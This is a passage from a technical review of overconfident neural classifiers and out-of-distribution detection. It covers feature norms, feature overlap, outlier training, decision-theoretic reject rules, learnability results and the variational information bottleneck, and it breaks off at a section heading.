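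Label smoothing removes the incentive to keep widening the gap between the correct logit and the others. It moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the other classes, as *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) describes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), about 4.5, and a larger gap raises the loss.

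*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated and generally overconfident, even on in-distribution inputs, and proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, although newer and more accurate networks had seemed likely to be even worse. Their calibration also suffered less from larger model size and from shifts in the data than that of earlier generations. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, so Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture plays a major part.

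Logit growth explains overconfidence better than it explains failures of detection. If training multiplied all logits by the same factor, confidence would rise on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, and their ranking would change little. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, applied temperature scaling to a CIFAR-10 network. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, fell from 0.022 to 0.015. The average AUROC over three OOD datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.868. This was a mild test because the network was already fairly well calibrated, but the result was as expected. Explaining why some unfamiliar inputs rank above familiar ones requires examining the features from which the network computes its logits.

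### Unfamiliar images often produce weak features

The last layer of a network takes a feature vector z and computes the logit of class i as w_i·z, where w_i is the weight vector for that class. This product equals ‖w_i‖‖z‖cos θ_i, where ‖z‖ is the length of the feature vector, called the feature norm, and θ_i is the angle between z and w_i. A smaller feature norm brings the logits closer together, as a higher temperature does, and so lowers confidence.

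Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that unfamiliar images tend to produce short feature vectors. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when a patch of the image matches the filter's pattern, and training tunes the filters to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An image with few of these patterns produces weak responses. If it has some of them, they rarely occur in the combinations found in training, so its feature vector aligns less well with the weights of any one class. In networks trained on five image datasets, unfamiliar images tended to have both shorter feature vectors and poorer alignment.

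Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula. It assumes that the K classes have weight vectors spread evenly in all directions, and that the features lie at the same angle to every class except the predicted one. If the weight vectors have length one, and c is the cosine of the angle to the predicted class, the confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (c + 1/(K − 1)))).

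With ten classes, a norm of 6 and perfect alignment (c = 1), this gives a confidence of 0.99. Halving the norm lowers the confidence to 0.76, while keeping the norm at 6 and reducing c to 0.5 lowers it to 0.81.

The even spread of the weights also seems to affect OOD detection. Pearce and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, evenly spread weights with tight, distant clusters of features minimise the regularised training loss. The weights of trained networks came reasonably close to this arrangement. They then froze the last layer of a small network in several arrangements and trained the rest on three of the ten digits. Every version reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights achieved a high AUROC on pictures of clothing. The versions differed only in how the last layer's weights were set, so this is good evidence that the arrangement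 of those weights affects OOD detection, though in a very small classifier.

In another test, they generated more than 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 × 9 pixels and selected the ones on which a digit-recognition network was most confident. These images were noisy but had visible features of the predicted digits, so high confidence was associated with digit-like patterns even in inputs unrelated to the training data.

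Familiar inputs can also produce weak features. Bahavan and colleagues found that clear digits produce strong activations and low-quality digits produce weak ones. A low norm can therefore indicate either an unfamiliar image or a likely mistake on a familiar kind of image. They also found that softmax confidence was often close to 1 across images whose norms varied widely, so the softmax output loses some of the information in the norm.

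### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar loss of confidence in a wider range of networks. They measured how close each network's predictions came to the best constant prediction. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

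Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, including one of text and two that required predicting a number instead of a class. They tested each network on shifted inputs, such as corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects or product reviews by new users. To measure each shift, they trained a second, simple classifier to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily this classifier told them apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the best constant prediction.

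In networks that predict a number together with a variance, the predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar, moving towards the large variance of the best constant prediction. This suggests that the outputs do not merely shrink towards zero, which would also make class probabilities more equal.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of their networks. The features of training inputs lie mostly in the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly. The features of shifted inputs lie partly outside these directions, so each multiplication by the weights loses some of the signal, and the loss accumulates with depth. The remaining signal comes mostly from the network's biases, which are constants that do not depend on the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction.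 They saw signals shrink in this way in digit networks, CIFAR-10 networks and a larger ImageNet network, and with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

The drift has exceptions. Digits altered by an adversarial attack produced larger feature norms than the originals and predictions further from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the images moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away from it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for the noisier faces. So an unfamiliar input can produce strong features if it contains a pattern the network relies on.

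Kang and colleagues did not test new classes, because every shifted input still belonged to one of the known classes. For the text dataset, they kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. This choice favours their hypothesis, because mistakes tend to have lower confidence than correct predictions even without any shift. Their measure is also an average over each dataset, which can fall even if the network's confidence stays near 1 on many inputs.

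A classifier can still be confident when its output drifts towards the constant. If 95% of the scans used to train a medical classifier were healthy, an output that drifted all the way to the constant would give an unfamiliar scan a 95% probability of being healthy.

These results are compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two concern different changes to an input. Kang and colleagues support their account with a theorem about ReLU networks without biases, for inputs of length at most 1. Multiplying the input of such a network by ten multiplies every feature and logit by ten. Suppose the network has two classes and produces a logit gap of 8 for a familiar image and 1 for an unfamiliar one, so its confidences are 0.9997 and 0.73. Making the unfamiliar image ten times brighter, which puts it far outside the valid range, raises its gap to 10 and its confidence to 0.99995.

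Unfamiliar photographs usually differ from the training images in their patterns rather than in their magnitude. Pearce and colleagues point out that in two-dimensional toy data, the most obvious way to create an outlier is to magnify a training point. Plots of such data therefore show confidence rising in almost every direction, so they are a poor guide to how a deep network treats images.

### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

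A classifier that has to distinguish tomatoes from cucumbers can succeed using colour alone. If it learns to discard everything else, a red fire engine will produce the same features as a tomato and get the same high confidence. No score computed from those features can distinguish the two. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap. In one of their examples, a network trained on some of the Fashion-MNIST classes mixed up digits and ankle boots.

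A case from clinical text looks similar. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes a language model that marks biomarker names in doctors' notes. The model correctly marked "ER" where it stood for oestrogen receptor, but also marked it, with a probability of 0.999, in a sentence about a patient admitted to the emergency room. Jiwani and colleagues did not compare the underlying features, so feature overlap is only a plausible explanation.

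Pearce and colleagues estimated how much overlap and what they call softmax extrapolation each contribute to poor OOD detection. In extrapolation, an unfamiliar input's features are unlike those of any training input but lie in a region where the softmax gives high confidence. A score that measured how common the features are in the training data would detect such an input but miss one whose features overlap with those of training inputs.

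They therefore trained the same architecture on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD inputs. They compared the entropy of the softmax output with a density score based on a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the features of the training data. They attributed the density score's improvement over entropy to extrapolation, and its remaining gap from a perfect AUROC to overlap.

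| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

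The published table gives the loss from overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7 percentage points. This must be a misprint for 10.7, which follows from the density score and agrees with the published mean.

On average, overlap caused a larger loss than extrapolation, which Pearce and colleagues note is contrary to common intuition. Extrapolation caused the larger loss for digits and clothing, where the density score was almost perfect. For the three sets of colour photographs, most of the loss remained even without the softmax.

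The split depends on the quality of the density score. If the Gaussian mixture fits the training features poorly, the resulting errors count as overlap, so the true share of overlap may be smaller. The figure for extrapolation also includes the effect of a separate problem, since ambiguous training images rightly get low confidence and so look as suspect as OOD images.

Pearce and colleagues also tested a different network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean leaves. The density score was nearly perfect on all five, so overlap caused no measurable loss. They credit pretraining, which gives a network more varied features than a narrow task requires. That is plausible, but they also changed the architecture and the datasets, and satellite images may simply be easy to distinguish from pets.

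### Training against noise images

Measurements on finished networks can show that weak features go with low confidence, but changing the training tests for causes more directly. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, and then blurring the result. They added a loss that penalised the network's highest class probability on each noise image. A stronger version, adversarial noise training, searched near each noise image for the variant on which the network was most confident, and lowered the confidence there.

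The table gives mean maximum confidence for the CIFAR-10 network, with one row for a house-number network.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
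| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms, house-number network | 72.2% | 36.4% | 14.8% |

The CIFAR-10 networks had the same architecture and almost the same test error, between 8.4% and 8.9%. The change in training therefore caused the drop in confidence on noise and house numbers, and a network can classify CIFAR-10 accurately without being highly confident on those images. Ordinary training contains no examples that would lower this confidence. However, the lack of noise images did not necessarily cause the high confidence, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

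For CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. Feature overlap would explain this, because many CIFAR-100 photographs share textures and shapes with CIFAR-10 classes and have very little in common with noise. It would also explain why confidence on the classroom photographs collapsed in a network trained on house numbers but not in one trained on photographs of objects and animals. Hein and colleagues did not examine the features, so this explanation remains an inference.

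The effect of such training can be local, as the row for adversarial noise shows. After plain noise training, the network's confidence was 10% on noise images but 98.5% on slightly altered versions of them. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) likewise found regions of high confidence at moderate distances in a classifier trained to give low confidence on outliers. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) reports that training on realistic outlier images improved detection more than training on synthetic ones such as Gaussian noise.

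### Training on blends of training images

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, generate outliers that lie closer to the real images. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They then match a cloud of random points to the codes of the training images using optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another with the least total movement. This divides the cloud into cells, one per training image. Where neighbouring cells belong to images with very different codes, a small step across the boundary leads to a very different image.

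Tang and colleagues select the 10% of boundaries with the largest angle between the two codes, blend the codes on either side and decode the result into images with features of both originals. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave these blends an average confidence of 91%, nearly as high as its confidence on real test images. During training, the blends make up half of each batch, and the added loss pushes the network towards equal class probabilities on them.

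For the CIFAR-10 network, mean maximum confidence fell from 84.2% to 13.2% on house numbers and from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 images. Unlike noise, the blends had a clear effect on CIFAR-100 images. For the CIFAR-100 network, the blends lowered confidence from 48.3% to 9.3% on house numbers but raised it from 56.3% to 61.9% on CIFAR-10 images.

Starting confidence also differs between studies. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned CIFAR-100 images 86.0% confidence here and 76.4% in the experiments of Hein and colleagues, so confidence depends considerably on how a network was trained.

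Tang and colleagues found that blends from the selected boundaries reduced confidence on OOD images more than blends made at randomly chosen boundaries or by mixing codes without using boundaries. The location of the artificial images therefore seems to matter, at least for the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST networks in this comparison. An autoencoder's images tend to be blurry, and a network might learn to be unsure about blur, but these results make that unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lower confidence.

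Tang and colleagues' table shows a higher test error with the method on all six training sets, although they write that it does not sacrifice accuracy. The error rose from 5.8% to 7.5% for CIFAR-10, from 23.0% to 27.7% for CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% for ImageNet. The case for a causal interpretation is therefore weaker than in the noise experiments, because the method changed both the classifier's ability to recognise the known classes and its confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

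ImageNet is the only one of the six datasets with large photographs, and the benefit there was much smaller. Across five OOD datasets, average confidence fell from 44.1% to 37.9%, but the average false positive rate at 95% true positives fell only from 65.2% to 63.2%. On texture images, confidence fell by almost eight percentage points while the false positive rate rose slightly. Lower average confidence is therefore not a reliable sign of better detection.

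The ImageNet figures also cannot all describe the same network on the same images. For the network trained on the blends, the paper reports an average confidence of 88.9%, an accuracy of 73.6% and an expected calibration error of 2.7 percentage points on ImageNet test images. The calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 15 percentage points.

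### Pulling the features of each class together

If features determine where unfamiliar inputs land, a loss that acts on the features should affect detection. Ray tested CenterLoss, which pulls the features of each training image towards the average for its class. Tighter clusters could leave more empty space in which unfamiliar inputs would stand out. The analysis by Pearce and colleagues also suggests this, since tight clusters are part of their ideal arrangement.

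Ray found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the average AUROC over house numbers, selected CIFAR-100 classes and noise was 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it. Accuracy was slightly higher with CenterLoss, at 93.4% against 93.1%. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters leave less room between the classes or distort the estimate of feature variation that the detector relies on. The experiments did not test either explanation.

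The comparison used one training run of each version. When Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss five times, the AUROC averaged 0.934 and ranged from 0.921 to 0.945. That range is twice as large as the difference between the two versions. The version without CenterLoss scored higher than all five runs, but Ray trained it only once, so chance could account for much of the gap.

The result is also weak evidence about softmax confidence, because Ray's detector doesn't use softmax entropy alone. It also uses the distance of an input's features from the class averages and their similarity to those averages. A small additional network, trained on noise and on 5,000 house-number images, turns the three measures into one score. CenterLoss could therefore harm the distance measure while leaving softmax confidence unchanged or even improving it. Testing whether compact features make a network more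 confident on unfamiliar images would require comparing the softmax outputs of both versions over several runs, which Ray did not do.

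## The decision theory of the two tasks

The faults described so far are specific to particular networks and training methods. But even a classifier with exactly correct class probabilities would need different scores to detect its errors and to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the two tasks depend on different properties of the data.

### The ideal scores

Let p(k|x) be the true probability that an in-distribution input x belongs to class k. The best classifier picks the most probable class, so its chance of error is r(x) = 1 − max_k p(k|x). Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, and rejecting the input, which hands it to a person, has a loss of c. Accepting the label then has an expected loss of r(x), so the system should reject the input whenever r(x) is greater than c. This is Chow's reject rule, which *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) dates to Chow's work between 1957 and 1970. Changing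 c moves the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of inputs by r(x).

Ranking by r(x) also gives the best AUROC for error detection. Let p_in(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs, which measures how common inputs like x are. The density of errors is proportional to r(x)·p_in(x), and that of correct predictions to (1 − r(x))·p_in(x). Dividing one by the other cancels p_in(x), so once r(x) is known, how common x is makes no difference to error detection.

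For OOD detection, let p_out(x) be the density of OOD inputs, and suppose a detector may flag at most 5% of in-distribution inputs. Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p_in(x) and correct detections in proportion to p_out(x). The detector should therefore flag the inputs with the highest ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) until it reaches the 5% limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), this strategy is the best one for any limit on false alarms, so the density ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ratio does not depend on the labels or on the loss assigned to a wrong prediction.

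Neither score determines the other. Making the classes harder to tell apart at x raises r(x) without changing the density ratio, and making inputs like x rarer changes the density ratio without changing r(x).

A real system has access to neither quantity. Substituting the softmax output for p(k|x) in Chow's rule gives the maximum softmax probability, which clearly justifies using this score to detect errors. No output of a classifier estimates the density ratio as directly.

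### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose each input is a single number x from one of two equally common classes. Both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, one with mean −1 and the other with mean 1. The best classifier chooses a class by the sign of x.

| x | Chance of error | p_in(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

The density of in-distribution inputs peaks at x = 0, where the classifier can only guess, so the input most likely to be misclassified is also the most typical one. At x = 8 the classifier is almost certain, even though in-distribution inputs practically never occur there. That certainty is justified if the input belongs to one of the two classes, but it is not evidence that the input belongs to either.

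Now suppose OOD inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The density ratio then rises with distance from zero, while the chance of error falls, so the two ideal scores rank all inputs in this range in opposite orders. For detecting OOD inputs, the density ratio has an AUROC of 0.88 and the ideal error score has an AUROC of 0.12.

Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. The ideal rule for avoiding errors rejected the region where outcomes were noisy, whereas the ideal rule for detecting out-of-distribution inputs rejected a region where training data were sparse.

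### The price of ranking errors first

Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of in-distribution inputs, and a score ranks all of these as most suspect, then the OOD inputs, then the correctly labeled inputs. Its AUROC for error detection is 1. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 0.90, because each OOD input ranks above the 90% of in-distribution inputs that are correctly labeled and below the other 10%. With an error rate of 24%, about that of Tang and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network, the AUROC for OOD detection would be 0.76. Conversely, a score that ranks OOD inputs first and orders all in-distribution inputs at random has an AUROC of 1 for OOD detection and 0.5 for error detection.

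A single score could be perfect at both tasks only if OOD inputs, errors and correct predictions never overlapped in the detector's input. The score would then rank OOD inputs first, errors second and correct predictions last, which works for error detection because that test contains no OOD inputs. In the Gaussian example with evenly spread OOD inputs, x = 0 has to rank above x = 1 for error detection and below it for OOD detection, so no single score can be ideal for both.

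### The case against classifier scores

Li, Lu and colleagues object to scores based on features and to scores based on uncertainty about the label. They looked for cases where each kind goes wrong. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, not whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is justified even though the images are in-distribution. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well scores separated these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, ImageNet networks were so confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, that logit-based scores performed at about chance level.

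Feature distances failed in a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Even when the features contain useful information, a detector may fail to isolate it. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required OOD examples, and directions chosen for one dataset worsened detection of others.

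They then tested several proposed remedies:

- **Combining scores.** Adding a feature distance to the maximum softmax probability helped some networks detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on new ImageNet-like classes.
- **Larger models.** With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, the maximum softmax probability of a small network also accepted 83% of images from new classes. For a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the figure was 56%.
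- **Outlier training.** A CIFAR-10 network trained to be unsure on outlier images became better at detecting most datasets of new classes, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.
- **An extra class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It assigned bottles and cans to "other" but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more.

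They also object to scores that measure disagreement between plausible networks, such as mutual information. With more training data, fewer networks remain plausible and the disagreement shrinks, but the density ratio stays the same. In an experiment with three classes and a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, more training data made OOD detection worse, and its performance approached that of a single network.

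These results show that the scores can fail, but some of the conclusions go beyond the evidence. To estimate how much of the failure is unavoidable, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution from OOD features. For the largest network, its AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect. They call this gap irreducible for any method, but a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

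Their language test is also harsher than it looks. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of OOD examples from the SNLI dataset, at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution examples. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, with sentences from image captions, so accepting its examples need not be a mistake. For the second dataset, QNLI, which has a different task, the paper reports acceptance rates of 83–88% in its table but above 92% in its text.

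### When unfamiliar inputs look ambiguous

Defenders of classifier scores can reply that a score doesn't have to measure the density ratio directly, as long as it ranks inputs in much the same order. Softmax confidence produces a similar ranking when unfamiliar inputs also look ambiguous to the classifier.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the OOD inputs come from a third class with mean 0 and variance 1, halfway between the two known classes. The density ratio is then √e / cosh(x), which is largest at zero and falls with distance from it, as does the chance of error. Low confidence is therefore the best possible OOD score, although its AUROC is only 0.64 because the third class overlaps heavily with the other two. Confidence ranked the evenly spread OOD inputs in exactly the wrong order earlier, with the same classifier and training data, so only the change in OOD distribution accounts for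 the difference.

A new class can lie closer to one known class than to the others. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where test inputs can belong to one class that is missing from training. Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and an image has a 90% chance of showing a fox. If the remaining 10% is split into 9% for cat and 1% for dog, then cat has a probability of 0.9 if the image shows a known class. If the 10% is split evenly, cat and dog each have a probability of 0.5. The chance of a fox is the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence carries no information about it.

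Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no confidence threshold matches the best rejection rule. They describe the best rule as the opposite of the usual one because it rejects inputs whose probability among the known classes is above a threshold. That threshold varies from input to input, so the result does not mean that confident predictions are more suspect in general.

Whether real images meet the condition is an empirical question. The weak features that Pearce and colleagues observed, and the drift towards a constant prediction that Kang and colleagues found, both tend to make unfamiliar inputs look ambiguous. Li, Lu and colleagues' own survey of 54 ImageNet models also gives the reply some support, because more accurate models generally had a higher AUROC for OOD detection with the maximum softmax probability. The relationship was close to linear at low and medium accuracy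 but less regular above about 75%, partly because some models had been pretrained on a larger image collection that included the new classes used in one of the tests.

The striped textures and the multi-label photographs are counterexamples to the general claim, so the reply holds only for some pairs of datasets. Ordinary training does not ensure that it holds for a new pair.

Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding a specialised OOD score to the maximum softmax probability helped considerably with far OOD inputs but little with near ones. Near inputs may often look ambiguous, in which case confidence would already capture much of the available signal. The specialised scores could also just fail on near inputs. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

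### Rejecting errors and OOD inputs together

In deployment, a system usually has to reject both likely errors and OOD inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rejection rule for given penalties. Let c_in be the penalty for rejecting an in-distribution input, c_out the penalty for accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out the penalty for accepting a wrong label on an in-distribution input. The penalties also reflect how common OOD inputs are.

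At a given x, rejecting costs c_in·p_in(x). Accepting costs (1 − c_in − c_out)·r(x)·p_in(x) for possible errors plus c_out·p_out(x) for possible OOD inputs. Dividing everything by p_in(x) gives the rule to reject whenever

(1 − c_in − c_out)·r(x) + c_out·p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

If c_out is zero, this rule reduces to Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to one, classification errors have zero weight and the rule depends only on the density ratio.

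For the two Gaussian classes with evenly spread OOD inputs, let c_in and c_out both be 0.2, so the loss for a wrong label is 0.6. The system should reject an input when the sum exceeds 0.2.

| x | Error term | OOD term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.041 | 0.341 | reject |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.116 | accept |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.370 | 0.371 | reject |
| 8 | about 0 | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ | reject |

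The system accepts inputs between about 0.5 and 2.7 on either side of zero. It rejects inputs closer to zero because their label is doubtful, and inputs farther out because they are probably OOD. A threshold on confidence alone could reject only the inputs near zero, and a threshold on density alone could reject only those farther out.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive a similar rule from a different starting point. They require the system to accept at least a given share of in-distribution inputs, and minimise a weighted average of the error rate on the in-distribution inputs it accepts and the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The best score is again r(x) plus a constant times the density ratio. If the classifier is not optimal, r(x) is the true probability that its chosen label is wrong.

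The two-threshold system of Li, Sha and colleagues accepts an input only if it passes both a test for errors and a separate test for OOD inputs. This can do better than either test alone. But if the true error chance and density ratio were available, the weighted sum would do better still, because it can reject an input that narrowly passes both tests.

Franc and colleagues tested their rule on an ImageNet network. They estimated r(x) from the softmax output, and the density ratio with a simple classifier trained on the network's features to separate ImageNet images from real OOD examples. They scored each method by their weighted average of errors and accepted OOD inputs, with equal weights, averaged over all acceptance requirements, so lower scores are better. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes similar to those in ImageNet, confidence alone scored 17.5%, the density ratio alone 14.1% and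 the weighted sum 6.1%.

In this comparison, the rule used information that a deployed system would rarely have, because the estimate came from examples of the same OOD dataset used in the test. A more realistic version learned the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of ImageNet and OOD images and scored 6.4%. When Franc and colleagues combined confidence with existing OOD scores, which need no OOD data, the best result they list for SSB-hard was 17.0%, barely better than confidence alone. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the OOD inputs.

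The exact formula may matter less than the quality of the estimates. An earlier method called SIRC multiplies functions of the two scores instead of adding them. When Franc and colleagues tuned both methods on the test data, SIRC scored 6.6% on SSB-hard and the weighted sum scored 5.9%. SIRC did slightly better on another set of new classes.

The ideal rule is optimal only with the true density ratio, and Narasimhan and colleagues' ImageNet results also illustrate how a poor estimate can hurt performance. They used existing scores in place of the ratio, without any OOD data for training. One version beat the maximum softmax probability on five of eight OOD datasets and did worse on the other three. Another, which used the size of the network's features, did worse on all eight.

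### Why OOD detection needs assumptions

With enough in-distribution data, we can estimate p_in accurately, but the data contain no information about p_out. In the Gaussian example, x = 8 should rank as more suspect than x = 0 if OOD inputs are evenly spread, but x = 0 should rank higher if they come from a third class between the other two. The training data are identical in both cases, so collecting more cannot determine which ranking is right.

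A detector that flags inputs where p_in is low is ideal only if p_out is flat or otherwise leads to the same ranking as the density ratio p_out/p_in. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, in-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density ratio rises steadily with x, but a detector based on low p_in also flags inputs far below zero, where OOD inputs are rarer than in-distribution ones. Its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio. A better density model does not necessarily improve detection. In ImageNet features, deliberately making a Gaussian model fit the in-distribution data worse improved its detection of new classes.

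*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility theorems for this problem. It calls OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only in-distribution training data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the data grow. The rate of convergence must hold for every pair of distributions under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, OOD detection is not learnable in this sense. For AUROC, the proof assumes only that two of the available scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

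OOD detection is difficult partly because the two distributions can overlap. Where both kinds of input occur, the decision with the lowest expected loss depends on how common OOD inputs are, which cannot be determined from the training data. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, OOD detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee has little practical value.

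In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the negative result. The absence of overlap does not make OOD detection learnable, even if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from one distribution to another and the detector can be any function. Any finite training sample is compatible with infinitely many OOD distributions, some of which lie in the gaps between the training examples, so a detector that guards against all of them has to reject nearly everything.

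Further assumptions make the problem solvable. If every OOD input lies at least a known distance from every possible in-distribution input, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer in-distribution inputs as the training set grows. If the in-distribution inputs also occupy a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. They prove similar guarantees for OOD inputs that may lie arbitrarily close to in-distribution ones, if one of the two densities changes smoothly.

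Franc and colleagues prove that the combined problem of rejecting errors and OOD inputs is also not learnable from in-distribution data alone. They call it futile to try to solve the problem without assumptions about the distributions. Their result concerns guarantees that must hold for every possible OOD distribution, so it does not imply that a given detector will fail on a given dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst cases in the theorems lack.

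## Experiments that compare the rate and other scores on both tasks

The ideal scores for the two tasks differ even for a perfect classifier. A direct way to check for this difference in practice is to compute two scores on one trained network. The predicted labels and mistakes are then the same for both scores, so any difference in AUROC comes from the scores themselves. With two different networks, the accuracy, mistakes and features would also differ. Information bottleneck classifiers suit this comparison because they provide an extra score, the rate, alongside the usual softmax output.

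### The variational information bottleneck

An ordinary classifier turns an image into one feature vector. An information bottleneck classifier turns it into a probability distribution over codes, which are short lists of numbers, and predicts the label from codes drawn at random from that distribution. The aim is to keep whatever helps to predict the label and discard the rest of the image. Formally, training should maximise

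I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X),

where X is the input, Y the label and Z the code. I stands for the mutual information between two quantities, meaning how much one of them reveals about the other, and β sets how strongly training compresses the input. Large networks cannot compute these terms exactly. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that ordinary training can optimise. The resulting classifier has three parts:

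- The encoder e(z|x) is a network that outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for each image x.
- The code distribution m(z) is a single distribution that should match the codes of all training images taken together.
- The decoder q(y|z) is a small softmax classifier that predicts the label y from a code z.

The loss for one training example is the usual cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(y|z) over codes z drawn from the encoder e(z|x), plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between e(z|x) and m(z). This divergence is the average of log e(z|x) − log m(z) over the same codes, and is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value for a single image is called the image's rate. The average rate over all images is an upper bound on the mutual information I(Z;X), so penalising the rate limits how much information about the input the codes can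 retain.

Alemi and colleagues varied the compression strength β on handwritten digits, with a fixed Gaussian as the code distribution. At β = 0.001 the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Above about 0.01 the error rate rose sharply, because the codes could no longer carry the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. As β approached zero, the encoder's Gaussians shrank almost to points, which made the network nearly deterministic.

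### The rate of two codes

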